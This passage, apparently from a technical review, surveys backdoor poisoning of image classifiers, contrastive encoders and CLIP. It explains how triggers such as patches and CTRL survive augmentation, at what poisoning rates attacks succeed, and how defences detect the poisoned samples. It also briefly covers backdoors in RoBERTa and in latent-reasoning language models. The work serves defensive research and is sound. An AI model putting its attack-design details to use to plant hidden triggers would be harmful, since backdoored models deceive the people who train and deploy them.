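The second step also filters out poisoned samples. A poisoned sample from another class has that class's features but the target class's label, so its loss tends to be high. A loss function designed for data with wrong labels widens the gap in loss between poisoned and clean samples.

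The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10. The attacker poisoned 5% of the training set in every attack except the clean-label one, where they poisoned 2.5% of the training set, equal to a quarter of the target class.

| Attack | No defence | DBD with a supervised extractor | SimCLR extractor, steps 1 and 2 only | Full DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| Blended | 98.3% | 99.9% | 6.2% | 1.7% |
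| WaNet | 98.6% | 98.4% | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Clean-label | 99.2% | 98.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |

The fourth column is the best evidence about the representations, because the final layers learned from the poisoned labels and could have used any clear sign of the trigger that the extractor preserved. These networks were about 82% accurate on clean images, so about 2% of images would land in any given wrong class if the errors were spread evenly. The trigger added only a few percentage points to that, so the final layers had little sign of it to use. With the ordinary loss function in step 2, Blended reached 12.2%, so SimCLR had not removed every trace of that trigger.

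Full DBD lowered clean accuracy by two to three percentage points. On a subset of ImageNet, it reduced attack success from above 90% to 0.3% or less, with little change in accuracy.

Wang and colleagues found that DBD failed when they added more samples poisoned with a faint chessboard pattern, with attack success approaching 100%. They suspect the repeated filtering during fine-tuning, since a few poisoned samples that pass as clean can teach the network the backdoor again. Their own nearest-neighbour filter left only 32 of 1,000 BadNets samples, but a classifier trained on the remaining data still had an attack success rate of 68.9%. Relabelling the images that the filter confidently rejected to match their neighbours reduced this to 4.2%. Both failures arise after SimCLR, when training uses the labels again.

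### Triggers that self-supervised encoders do learn

However, removing the labels does not make training safe. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), Saha, Tejankar and colleagues had already planted backdoors in self-supervised encoders. They put a coloured patch on half the images in one of the 100 classes of ImageNet-100, or 0.5% of the training set. After self-supervised training, they fitted a linear classifier to a small set of clean, labelled images and tested it on images with the patch.

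The table gives the average number of patched test images from other classes, out of 4,950, that the classifier assigned to the target class.

| Training method | Makes two views of an image alike? | Encoder trained on clean data | Encoder trained on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | Yes | 23 | 461 |
| BYOL | Yes | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | Yes | 13 | 830 |
| Jigsaw (reordering image pieces) | No | 47 | 58 |
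| RotNet (predicting rotation) | No | 49 | 63 |

The attack worked only with the methods that match views. It had a small effect on masked autoencoders, which reconstruct hidden parts of an image, but that result isn't directly comparable because the whole network was fine-tuned.

Saha and colleagues propose that a patch with a fixed appearance is easy to match between views, so the encoder learns to detect it. Because the patch appears only with the target class, the encoder comes to treat it as part of that class. Another possible explanation is that the encoder ties the patch directly to the class's ordinary features by matching a view that contains the patch with one that doesn't. When the researchers put the patch in only one of the two views, the number of errors fell from 461 to 52, which is strong evidence against this second explanation.

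*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) describes CTRL, an attack that adds a faint repeating pattern to the whole image. This trigger is harder to remove because a crop of any part of the image still contains it. The poisoned images again all came from the target class, and they made up 1% of the training set. The attack success rates below are for SimCLR.

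| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in a fixed corner | 10.5% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Patch in a random position | 33.2% | 4.2% | 10.2% |
| CTRL | 85.3% | 68.8% | 20.4% |

Random guessing would give 10%, 1% and 1%, so the corner patch had essentially no effect. Cropping often cuts off a corner, while a patch nearer the centre is more likely to appear in both views.

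### How the trigger picks up the target's features

Li, Pang and colleagues explain CTRL with a simple model. Let x be an image of the target class and r the trigger, and suppose the encoder mixes their representations:

f(x with r) = (1 − α)f(x) + αf(r),

where α is the weight of the trigger. Writing x′ and r′ for the image and trigger in the other view, the similarity of the two views is

(1 − α)² f(x)·f(x′) + α² f(r)·f(r′) + α(1 − α)[f(x)·f(r′) + f(r)·f(x′)].

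The first two terms match the content with itself and the trigger with itself. The last term grows as the trigger's representation moves toward that of the target class, so training the network to make the views alike can bring the two representations together. Adding the trigger to an image from another class then gives it part of the target class's representation. If the poisoned images came from every class, the same term would pull the trigger's representation in many directions at once.

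The model assumes that content and trigger mix linearly, which is only approximately true of some encoders. Under further assumptions, Li, Pang and colleagues prove that the average similarity between triggered images from other classes and clean target-class images is at least α − ε/(2(1 − α)), where ε is small. With ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.40 at α = 0.5, peaks at about 0.55 near α = 0.78, and falls to −0.05 at α = 0.95. They take this to mean that a trigger can be too strong. They also measured a fall in the similarity itself, which the falling lower bound alone does not prove.

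The researchers took 1,000 triggered images from all classes of CIFAR-10 and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each among augmented clean images. As they strengthened the trigger, the share of neighbours from the target class rose from near zero to 100%, then dropped back to zero. Attack success followed the same path with a delay, but under supervised training it rose to about 100% and stayed there.

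Triggered images seem to acquire the target's meaning as well as its label. When the target was "truck" and the final classifier had no such class, it tended to label triggered images "bus", "pickup truck" or "train". Saha and colleagues saw something similar with a Rottweiler target on the full ImageNet, where the five most common wrong answers were all dog breeds.

### The entanglement ratio

In 2023 much the same group compared supervised and contrastive backdoors directly. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, poisoned 1% of the training set, usually with images from the target class under both kinds of training. To measure overlap, they defined an entanglement ratio. They pooled equal numbers of clean images from each class with the same number of poisoned images, which they treated as an extra class. For a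 separate set of clean target-class images, they then found the k nearest neighbours of each in the pool:

ER(c) = average share of those neighbours that belong to class c.

A high value for the poisoned class means clean target-class images have many poisoned neighbours. The CTRL measurement instead starts from triggered images and counts their clean neighbours.

| Dataset | Ratio for poisoned images, supervised | Ratio for poisoned images, contrastive |
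|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | About the same as for other non-target classes | Much higher than for other non-target classes |
| CIFAR-100 | About the same as for other non-target classes | Much higher; about 31% with MoCo |
| ImageNet-100 | About the same as for other non-target classes | Much higher than for other non-target classes |

The 31% for MoCo on CIFAR-100 was about equal to the ratio for clean target-class images. The pool contained equal numbers of both, so the ratios would be similar if the two groups were thoroughly mixed.

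The comparison is easiest to interpret on CIFAR-10, where 1% of the training set is 500 images, a tenth of the target class. In CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, 1% of the training set is about the size of a whole class, so the encoder may have seen few or no target-class images without the trigger.

Supervised training separated the poisoned images from clean images of the target class, even though most of them belonged to that class and had matching content. The contrastive result is less surprising, because an encoder unaffected by the trigger would also place these images with the rest of their class. The ratio therefore doesn't show whether the encoder learned to link the trigger to the target. The CTRL measurement does show this, because it includes triggered images from other classes, which also moved to the target class.

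It may still be possible to find the poison when the ratio is high. If three poisoned images lie at −0.1, 0 and 0.1 on a line and clean target-class images lie at −3, −1, 1 and 3, the three nearest neighbours of the clean image at 1 are all poisoned, which gives a high ratio. But the poisoned images still form a compact group and are one another's nearest neighbours.

Li, Pang and colleagues found that in a SimCLR model trained on CIFAR-10, triggered inputs lay much closer together than the images of any clean class. OPTICS, a clustering method that finds dense regions, identified 99.6% of the poisoned images without flagging any clean ones.

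Methods designed for supervised networks did much worse. Activation clustering gave the target class a lower silhouette score than some clean classes, even when given the true labels. SCAn, which fits one or two groups to each class, detected 28.0% of CTRL's triggered inputs while wrongly flagging 0.5% of clean ones. It detected 63.0% when a supervised attack used the same pattern and 97.0% when a supervised attack used a patch. Both the trigger and the training method therefore contribute to the difficulty.

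Li, Pang and colleagues also argue that DBD would fail against these attacks, because a classifier was about as confident on poisoned images as on clean target-class ones. They compared only those confidence scores and did not run the full defence. But DBD's filter relies on a conflict between an image's content and its label, which poisoned images from the target class do not have.

### Why the studies disagree

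Two things account for most of the disagreement: whether the trigger survives augmentation, and which images the attacker poisons.

| Source of poisoned images | Augmentation usually destroys the trigger | The trigger often survives |
|---|---|---|
| Target class only | Corner patch: attack success at chance level | CTRL: triggered images from other classes move to the target class |
| Many classes | BadNets: poisoned samples stay near their true classes | Random-position patch: accuracy on triggered images falls, but no class becomes the target |

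The bottom-right result comes from Saha and colleagues, who put the patch on a random 5% of all training images. Accuracy on test images with the patch was 41.7%, compared with 46.6% for a clean encoder. This drop was about the same as in their targeted attack, which used a tenth as many poisoned images. They believe that because the patch had appeared with every class, the encoder did not associate it with any particular one.

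None of these experiments varied both factors, and the four results come from different datasets and methods. But the pattern fits the contrastive loss. The encoder can learn a trigger only if it survives augmentation, and can associate it with a class only if the trigger appears mainly with that class.

The labels used to train the final classifier also matter. In a supervised attack, the classifier learns from the poisoned labels, so it can assign a separate region of triggered images to the target class. Saha and colleagues trained their classifier on clean labels only. That training doesn't teach the classifier to give a distant, separate cluster the target label, so triggered images must fall on the target's side of a boundary drawn for clean data. This would explain why a very strong trigger still works with supervised training but makes the attack fail in CTRL.

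### Captions and clusters in place of labels

Image-text models fall between the two kinds of training. CLIP, the best known, trains an image encoder and a text encoder with a contrastive loss that pairs each image with its caption. An attacker can add a trigger to varied images and give them all captions naming the target. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes how this pulls triggered images toward the target's text. The captions act as false labels, so one would expect triggered images to form a separate cluster again.

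Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that poisoned images formed a tight cluster far from clean data in a t-SNE plot. They then scored each image by its distance to its 16th nearest neighbour in a random batch of 1,024. If 0.01% of the dataset is poisoned, a poisoned image has about a 90% chance of being the only one in its batch. In that case, all its neighbours are clean images, which are far away. The researchers therefore describe poisoned images as having sparse neighbourhoods, even though these images form a tight group in the full dataset.

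The table shows the attack success rate and the chance that a poisoned image scores higher than a clean one (guessing would give 50%). At most 0.1% of the whole dataset was poisoned.

| Attack | ResNet-50: attack success | ResNet-50: detection | Vision transformer: attack success | Vision transformer: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Blended | 75.9% | 99.8% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
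| WaNet | 83.8% | 99.8% | 12.2% | 98.5% |
| Clean-label patch | 95.0% | 96.8% | 19.0% | 69.2% |
| Several triggers and targets | 74.7% | 98.5% | 36.2% | 78.3% |

On ResNet-50, detection was weakest for the clean-label attack, and it was much weaker still on the vision transformer. The clean-label attack's images already matched their captions, so training on the captions did less to separate them from clean images. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) describes BLTO as optimising triggers to lie close to the target class in a contrastive encoder, yet BLTO's detection score in the ResNet-50 version of CLIP was 99.9%.

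Huang, Erfani and colleagues also found a cluster of 798 near-identical birthday cake pictures with the same caption in a public dataset of captioned images. No attacker is known to have planted them. A trigger reconstructed from a publicly released CLIP model redirected 98.9% of test images.

*DEFUSE* (2026) reports that most detectors made for supervised models fail on self-supervised encoders, and *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) says that defences based on labels or predictions work poorly on CLIP. These findings are compatible with the high scores above, which came from distances between representations, without labels or predictions.

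In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (October 2026), Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues studied networks that sort images into clusters without labels or captions. These networks are trained with two losses. One makes the representations of two views of an image alike, as in SimCLR, and the other makes each cluster contain the same images under both views. Zhou and colleagues argue that a surviving trigger first draws poisoned images together and that the second loss then keeps them in the same cluster.

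Each class had its own trigger, 10% of the training set was poisoned, and the test images carried another class's trigger. On ImageNet-10, clustering accuracy fell from 88.4% for clean images to 73.3% for triggered ones. On STL-10, another ten-class dataset, it fell from 76.5% to 10.4%. The same triggers hardly affected a network trained without poisoned images. When only one ImageNet-10 class was poisoned, accuracy on triggered images was 80.5%, so a trigger learned with one class still affected others.

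A medium-sized patch reduced accuracy the most on ImageNet-10. Accuracy was 82.9% with a smaller patch and 79.4% with a larger one, which resembles the rise and fall that Li, Pang and colleagues measured for CTRL. Zhou and colleagues suggest that augmentation weakens small patches, while large patches interfere with the image content that would tie them to a class. Their experiments do not isolate the effect of either loss, so it is unclear how much the second loss strengthens the backdoor.

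## 2021 to 2026: When the cluster forms during training and what becomes of it

Networks trained with labels usually learn a trigger very early. For each of nine attacks, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data and compared the average training loss on poisoned and clean images. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to an image's label. The loss fell faster on the poisoned images for all nine attacks, and for six the loss on those images was almost zero after two epochs.

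The other three were SIG, which adds stripes to images without changing their labels, and FC and LBA, which work through the network's internal features. A lower poisoning rate also slowed learning with BadNets, where the loss on poisoned examples fell fastest when 10% of the whole training set was poisoned, more slowly at 5%, and slowest at 1%.

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, confirms that stronger triggers and higher poisoning rates speed up learning. It also contains a clearer exception to the pattern of backdoors being learned first. In some BadNets runs, the poisoned loss fell more slowly than the clean loss, yet the finished backdoor worked well. Trigger size may partly explain the slower learning, since *Mithridates* (2023) found that smaller patterns are harder to learn.

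The usual explanation for the speed is that a trigger is a simple feature that always comes with the same label. *BackdoorBench* adds that poisoned samples produce much larger gradients than clean ones, especially in early epochs, and should push the weights in more similar directions because they share a target label. *Setting the Trap* (2023) offers related evidence from the language model RoBERTa. A small classifier that used only features from the frozen model's lower layers quickly learned to detect a trigger word, whereas the meaning needed to classify clean text emerges only in higher layers.

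Networks can learn poisoned samples quickly even when the labels are correct. *DLP* (2024) reports higher early training accuracy on poisoned samples for both a clean-label and a dirty-label attack. Li, Pang and colleagues poisoned mostly target-class images, and the supervised loss still fell faster on the poisoned images for all three trigger types they tried. The difference was largest on CIFAR-100, where the ordinary task is harder.

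Contrastive learning tends to mix poisoned and clean target-class images. Under it, the losses on poisoned and clean images fell at nearly the same pace on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. Li, Pang and colleagues take this as a sign that the encoder learns trigger and content together. But an encoder can match two views of an image using the content, the trigger or both, so similar loss curves don't show when it learned the trigger.

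### A falling loss and a forming cluster

Supervised loss curves don't show when the cluster forms either, because the loss depends only on the class probabilities. Poisoned samples could form a separate cluster and still have the same loss as clean images of the target class if the two groups differ only in directions that don't affect those probabilities.

A difference in loss is more informative. If poisoned samples have a loss of 0.05 and clean images of the target class have a loss of 1, the network gives the target label a probability of about 95% for the poisoned samples and 37% for the clean images, so their representations must differ. The curves of Li, Koren and colleagues suggest such a difference in the first epochs but don't establish it, because they average the clean loss over all classes, and the network may learn the target class faster than the others.

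The difference in loss also fades. After 20 epochs of ordinary training on data poisoned with BadNets, Li, Koren and colleagues picked out the 1% of training images with the lowest loss. Only 26% of these were poisoned on CIFAR-10 and 21% on a subset of ImageNet, but 89% were on traffic signs. Picking at random would be expected to give 10%. By contrast, Tran and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found latent separation in fully trained networks.

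To keep the losses apart, Anti-Backdoor Learning changes the training objective for the first 20 epochs. For an image with loss ℓ, it minimises

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, with γ = 0.5.

Training proceeds as usual while an image's loss is above 0.5, but below that the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. The loss on clean images stays near the threshold, while the loss on poisoned images drops below it because the network learns them so quickly. With this change, every image in the 1% with the lowest loss was poisoned on all three datasets.

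The method then trains normally for 60 epochs. In the last 20 epochs, it raises the loss on the isolated images while lowering it on the rest. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, and clean accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.8%.

Attacks that the network learned quickly were not always easy to detect in the hidden layer. Activation clustering and spectral signatures identified poisoned samples well for BadNets and for Trojan, which uses a trigger derived from a trained network, but did poorly for three other attacks that the network learned within two epochs. The poisoned samples in those attacks may still have been separate from the clean ones, since the results from SPECTRE show that a method can fail by measuring along the wrong direction.

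### What neural collapse predicts

Late in training, the representations of images with the same label move toward their common mean, a phenomenon called neural collapse. The standard theory assumes that training can set each representation freely, regardless of what the image shows. Under this assumption, the representation of a truck labelled "deer" should end up with those of the deer.

The covariance formula for a poisoned class makes the prediction precise. Let V be the total variance of a group, summed over all directions, and let ε be the poisoned share of the target class. With D for the clean images, W for the poisoned ones, F for the two together and Δ for the gap between their means,

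V_F = (1 − ε)V_D + εV_W + ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖².

No term on the right can be negative. If the class collapses completely, so that V_F goes to zero, each term must go to zero, including the gap. Before that point, the gap obeys

‖Δ‖ ≤ √(V_F / (ε(1 − ε))).

This bound is loose when only a small share of the class is poisoned. At 3%, the gap can be up to 5.9 times the typical (root-mean-square) distance of an image from the class mean. A class can therefore look nearly collapsed even if a few poisoned samples lie far from the rest.

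Measures of neural collapse compare the spread within a class with the distance between classes, whereas a detector compares the gap between clean and triggered examples with the spread inside each group. Suppose the gap is 10 and each group has a standard deviation of 1. If training shrinks everything in that class by a factor of 1,000, the groups have practically merged by the standard of neural collapse, but their means are still ten standard deviations apart. The silhouette score would not change, because it is a ratio of distances. Whether the groups become indistinguishable depends on whether the gap shrinks faster than the spread, which the theory does not predict for a network still in training.

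### Measurements in backdoored networks

Gu, Javidi and colleagues tracked several measures of collapse during training, in clean and backdoored networks. Their CIFAR-10 networks fitted every training image by about epoch 120, and training continued to epoch 350. Backdoored networks generally collapsed more slowly and less completely than clean ones.

The exception was the spread within classes on CIFAR-10, but this measure is averaged over all classes, which could easily hide a poisoned cluster. Suppose an attacker moves 1% of every other CIFAR-10 class into the target class, and the gap between the poisoned and clean groups is three times the typical distance of an image from its own group's mean. If both groups have the same spread as an ordinary class, the average spread over ten classes rises by only about 7%. On CIFAR-100, where the same rate makes half the target class poisoned, the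 rise is about 2%. The differences measured on CIFAR-100 are about that small and go in both directions.

Another of their measures, the share of training images whose nearest class mean belongs to a different class from the one the network predicts, has the opposite problem. On traffic signs, it was zero for a clean network, 1.7% with 5% of the whole training set poisoned, 6.9% with 10% and 16.8% with 20%. The measure weights all 43 classes equally, so the target class can contribute at most 1/43, or 2.3 percentage points. Most of the mismatch at the two higher rates must therefore come from other classes. Heavy poisoning disturbed the representations of clean images too, so the weaker collapse doesn't show that the poisoned images formed a separate cluster.

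Granziol measured distances to the target class in a CIFAR-10 network with 1% of the training set poisoned. The clean means of the nine other classes lay 5.1 to 6.2 units from the clean target mean, and adding the trigger to the images reduced these distances to 1.1 to 1.8 units. This shift is most of the movement that neural collapse predicts. Triggered images also varied less among themselves than clean images of the same class.

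One row of Granziol's table suggests that triggered images have their own region close to the target class, and that the remaining distance is not just the result of their moving too little. Adding the trigger to images that already belonged to the target class moved their mean 1.9 units away from the clean mean, further than the triggered mean of any other class. If the network treated triggered images as ordinary members of the target class, the trigger should have left these images roughly where they were.

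The distances alone don't show whether that region overlaps with the clean one. Clean target images were typically 2.2 from their mean, which is larger than any of these shifts, but that figure combines variation in every direction, so the spread along the direction of the shift could be much smaller. The table also doesn't separate training images from test images, and it covers only one point in training.

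*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) tracks representations during training in language models that reason in vectors instead of words. As a backdoor formed, the variance within classes fell steadily over the epochs, by a factor of more than 10,000 on two reasoning datasets, while attack success rose and fell. So the representations can keep contracting without a matching change in the output. However, the variance within classes does not measure the gap between triggered and clean inputs.

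None of these studies tracks that gap from epoch to epoch, so none directly tests the central prediction that poisoned and clean training images of the target class merge late in training.

### Subgroups that survive collapse

The best indirect test uses no poisoned images, but it resembles a poisoned class in that it puts two kinds of image under one label. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as "airplane and dog", and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. They measured the average squared distance between the original classes throughout training.

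The representations grouped first by original class and later by label. By the usual measures the network collapsed to five clusters, but within each cluster the two original classes were still visibly separate after 1,000 epochs.

Yang and colleagues tested how much information was left by reducing each cluster to two dimensions with t-SNE, splitting it in two with k-means, and training a linear classifier on the original representations with the ten recovered labels. The classifier reached more than 93% accuracy on the ten-class test set, about the same as a network trained on the true labels. t-SNE can exaggerate gaps between groups, but that alone would not make the groups match the original classes so well.

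Classes trained under one label also separated more clearly when their images differed more. When Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100's 20 natural groupings, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped, while buses, pickup trucks and trains stayed separate from those two. Random groupings gave much clearer separation. By analogy, a triggered truck labelled as a deer should stay more separate from clean deer than a clean-label poisoned deer would, unless the network treats the trigger itself as a large difference.

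They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on four well-separated Gaussian clusters that share two labels. After a suitable number of training steps, two points from the same cluster have far closer representations than two points from different clusters with the same label.

The analogy to backdoors is limited because each merged class made up half of its label, whereas poisoned samples are often a small minority. The experiment also has no equivalent of a trigger that overrides the content. The effect depended on the learning rate and on weight decay, which penalises large weights, and it appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG. Still, the experiment shows that collapse in the usual sense doesn't by itself erase a subgroup. The same distance measurements would also work on poisoned data, with the poisoned samples counted as an extra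 class.

### Triggered inputs at test time

Even complete collapse on the training data would not constrain how the network represents test inputs. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) defines collapse on training data as the representation of every training image converging to the mean for its label. For test data, it defines a strong version, in which the representation of each new image converges to the mean for its correct class, and a weak version, in which it converges to any class mean.

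The strong version of collapse on test images is implausible because the definition requires it to hold for training sets of any size, so a network trained on only ten images would have to place every new image correctly. The weak version is possible in principle, but neither occurred in the experiments, even in a ResNet-18 that did collapse on its CIFAR-10 training images. Larger training sets brought test images closer to collapse but weakened collapse on the training images.

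The prediction therefore covers poisoned training samples, which the network has fitted, but not new triggered inputs. Granziol applies it to both. Poisoned training images could cluster tightly with the target class while new triggered images remain scattered around it. However, Hui and colleagues did not study backdoors, and a trigger that looks identical in every image may carry over to new inputs better than ordinary content does. Comparing the gap on poisoned training images with the gap on new triggered images in the same network would show whether the prediction also holds for new inputs.

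### Augmentation, regularisation, stopping and fine-tuning

Changes to training affect how well a backdoor works, but the experiments below measured attack success and not separation. Li, Koren and colleagues turned off data augmentation when they trained their backdoored networks because augmentation weakens the attacks, so their fast loss curves may overstate how quickly a network learns a backdoor in ordinary training.

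Granziol tested augmentation together with a penalty on the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes in the image. Augmentation did little alone but helped when combined with the penalty. The table shows the results with augmentation and 2% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set poisoned.

| Strength of penalty | Clean accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Clean accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
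|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

With the strongest penalty, the network had hardly learned the backdoor by epoch 90 but had largely learned it by epoch 450. Stopping early would help in that case, but would lower clean accuracy by about four percentage points. It is unlikely to help in ordinary training, where the network usually learns the backdoor first. Gu, Javidi and colleagues measured 94.8% attack success in a network trained to epoch 120 and 95.1% in one trained to epoch 350. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) reports that some training settings produce models that are accurate on clean data and resist backdoors.

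Fine-tuning on clean data has uneven effects. Gu, Javidi and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with a method that replaces the final layer's weights with a random set of equally long, equally spaced vectors, the arrangement that neural collapse produces. The method then freezes those weights and fine-tunes the rest of the network. The attacker had poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

| Network and attack | Attack success before | Plain fine-tuning, 5% clean data | Plain fine-tuning, 1% clean data | New final layer, 5% clean data | New final layer, 1% clean data |
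|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, BadNets | 95.1% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| ResNet-18, Trojan | 99.9% | 3.1% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Vision transformer, BadNets | 87.1% | 20.5% | 36.9% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Vision transformer, Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10.8% | 10.1% |

Replacing the final layer removes the weights that tied triggered representations to the target class. A network can still learn a backdoor with a symmetric final layer, though. When Gu, Javidi and colleagues froze one before training on poisoned data, the attack succeeded 90.7% of the time.

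A result from Li, Koren and colleagues is weak evidence of separation. They removed the 20% of images that their method ranked as most suspicious from BadNets-poisoned data and fine-tuned the network on the rest. Attack success stayed at 99.1% when they fine-tuned every layer but fell to 22.3% when they fine-tuned only the last. If triggered test images had the same representations as clean target-class images, no new final layer could reject one group and accept the other. But clean accuracy also fell, from 85.4% to 77.7%, which is almost the drop one would expect if the network had stopped recognising the target class altogether.

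### Why a defence returns to its first reference model

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, exploit both the early learning of triggers and the cluster itself. Their defence, HARVEY, deliberately trains a network to specialise in the backdoor and uses it to find poisoned samples:

1. Train an ordinary network for 20 epochs and mark the half of the training images with the lowest loss as suspicious.
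2. Start a new network, the reference model. In each round, train it on suspicious images for ten epochs, then spend one epoch making it unlearn the others. Use it to divide the whole dataset again, and pass on the most suspicious images to the next round.
3. Take the images that the last reference model marks as suspicious and divide them again with the reference model from the first round.
4. Train a final network on everything judged clean.

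The loss in these steps is C(1 − p), where p is again the probability of the image's label and C is a constant. In the second step, HARVEY sets the threshold at C/2, so an image is suspicious when the reference model gives its label a probability above one half.

This explains why the last reference model is unreliable for detecting poison in the target class. After many rounds, it has trained mostly on poisoned samples, nearly all of which carry the target label. It then gives that label to most clean target-class images, so they fall below the threshold along with the poisoned ones. Deleting every suspicious sample would remove most of the target class and reduce accuracy.

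The first reference model retains some ability to perform the ordinary task. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the whole training set poisoned by the Blended attack, a t-SNE plot shows poisoned and clean images in two separate clusters, especially within the target class. The model's loss also separates them, so HARVEY can recover many of the clean images.

"First" refers to the first round of backdoor-focused training, on a selected half of the data in which up to a fifth of the images were poisoned, not to an early epoch of ordinary training. The last model's loss failed to distinguish poisoned from clean images, but two groups with low loss can still form separate clusters. The result is therefore not evidence that clusters form early in training and later merge.

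Across six attacks on a ResNet-18, HARVEY detected at least 98.5% of the poisoned samples. Between 25% and 44% of the images it discarded were clean, but the final networks still averaged about 93.5% accuracy on clean images, compared with 93.8% without a defence. The attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. When Zhao and Wressnegger passed the original poisoned dataset through a final network, the network classified the poisoned images by their original content. The trigger alone did not set those images apart, so the separate cluster came from training on the poisoned samples.

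## 2018 to 2026: How separation is measured, and why the measures disagree

A network's loss can fail to reveal a cluster, but measures computed directly from the representations also disagree. For example, the poisoned warning signs that Chen and colleagues studied had a low silhouette score even though 2-means separated them perfectly.

Some measures require a list of the poisoned samples, which researchers have when they planted the poison themselves. These include the silhouette score of the true clean and poisoned groups, the error of a classifier trained to tell the groups apart, several distances between distributions, and the entanglement ratio used for contrastive learning. A defender without this list must find the groups first, so their measure can fail even when the groups are far apart.

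Qi and colleagues reported both kinds of measure for the same attacks on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-20 and 150 poisoned samples. The table shows the silhouette score of the true clean and poisoned groups and the share of poisoned samples that each of four detectors removed, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | Silhouette, true groups | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
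|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.47 | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Dynamic (trigger varies by image) | 0.44 | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| Clean-label | 0.40 | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |
| ISSBA (faint trigger that varies by image) | 0.39 | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% |
| TaCT (source-specific) | 0.29 | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | 0.26 | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |

For ISSBA, activation clustering removed nothing and SPECTRE removed everything. SCAn did better on TaCT than on the dynamic attack, even though the dynamic attack had a much higher silhouette score. Several averages are close to one third or two thirds, which suggests that a detector often succeeded completely in some runs and failed completely in others.

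The share of poisoned samples removed is also a poor predictor of whether the backdoor survives retraining. Spectral signatures removed about 63% of the poisoned samples for both the ISSBA and TaCT attacks, but the attack success rate after retraining was 1.1% for ISSBA and 96.4% for TaCT.

### A low silhouette score with almost no overlap

The following example is this report's own calculation. Suppose the clean and poisoned representations form two round Gaussian clouds in 64 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in every direction and means 6 apart. The squared distance between two points in the same cloud averages 2 × 64 = 128, so they are typically √128 ≈ 11.3 apart. For two points in different clouds, the average is 128 + 6² = 164, and the typical distance is 12.8. The silhouette score is therefore about

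(12.8 − 11.3)/12.8 ≈ 0.12.

A flat boundary halfway between the means, at right angles to the line joining them, misclassifies only points that lie more than three standard deviations from their own mean toward the other mean. These are about 0.13% of points.

The silhouette score is low because distances add up the variation in all 64 directions, and 63 of them contain only noise, while the boundary uses only the direction that separates triggered from clean inputs. With the same gap and the same boundary error, the silhouette score would be about 0.7 in two dimensions and 0.02 in 512. Scores may therefore not be comparable between networks whose last hidden layers differ in size.

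Real representations vary more in some directions than in others. In the next table, the gap stays at 6 and the total variance at 64, but the variance along the line between the means changes. The remaining variance is spread evenly over the other directions.

| Variance along the line between the means | Silhouette score | Boundary error | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.12 | About one in a billion | 12 |
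| 1 | 0.12 | 0.13% | 6 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 15.9% | 2 |

The silhouette score hardly changes, while the groups go from almost perfectly separable to substantially overlapping. A low score is thus compatible with either.

### Distances between known groups

The Mahalanobis distance D in the last column measures the gap in units of the spread along it:

D² = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ,

where Δ is the difference between the means and Σ is the covariance within each group. For two Gaussian groups with the same covariance, the best linear boundary that treats both groups equally has an error of Φ(−D/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A distance of 6 gives the 0.13% above.

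*Checkerboard* (2026) derives a closely related result using the Fisher ratio. For any direction w, this ratio is the squared gap between the projected means divided by the sum of the two projected variances, (w·Δ)²/(wᵀSw), where Δ is the difference between the means and S = Σ₀ + Σ₁ is the sum of the covariances. The ratio is largest when w is proportional to S⁻¹Δ, where it equals ΔᵀS⁻¹Δ. If the covariances are equal, this is half of D². Directions with little variation get more weight, as in the whitening methods.

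"Fisher ratio" can also mean a cruder quantity. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) divides the squared gap by the variance averaged over all features, which gives 18 in every row of the table, while the best-direction version gives 72, 18 and 2.

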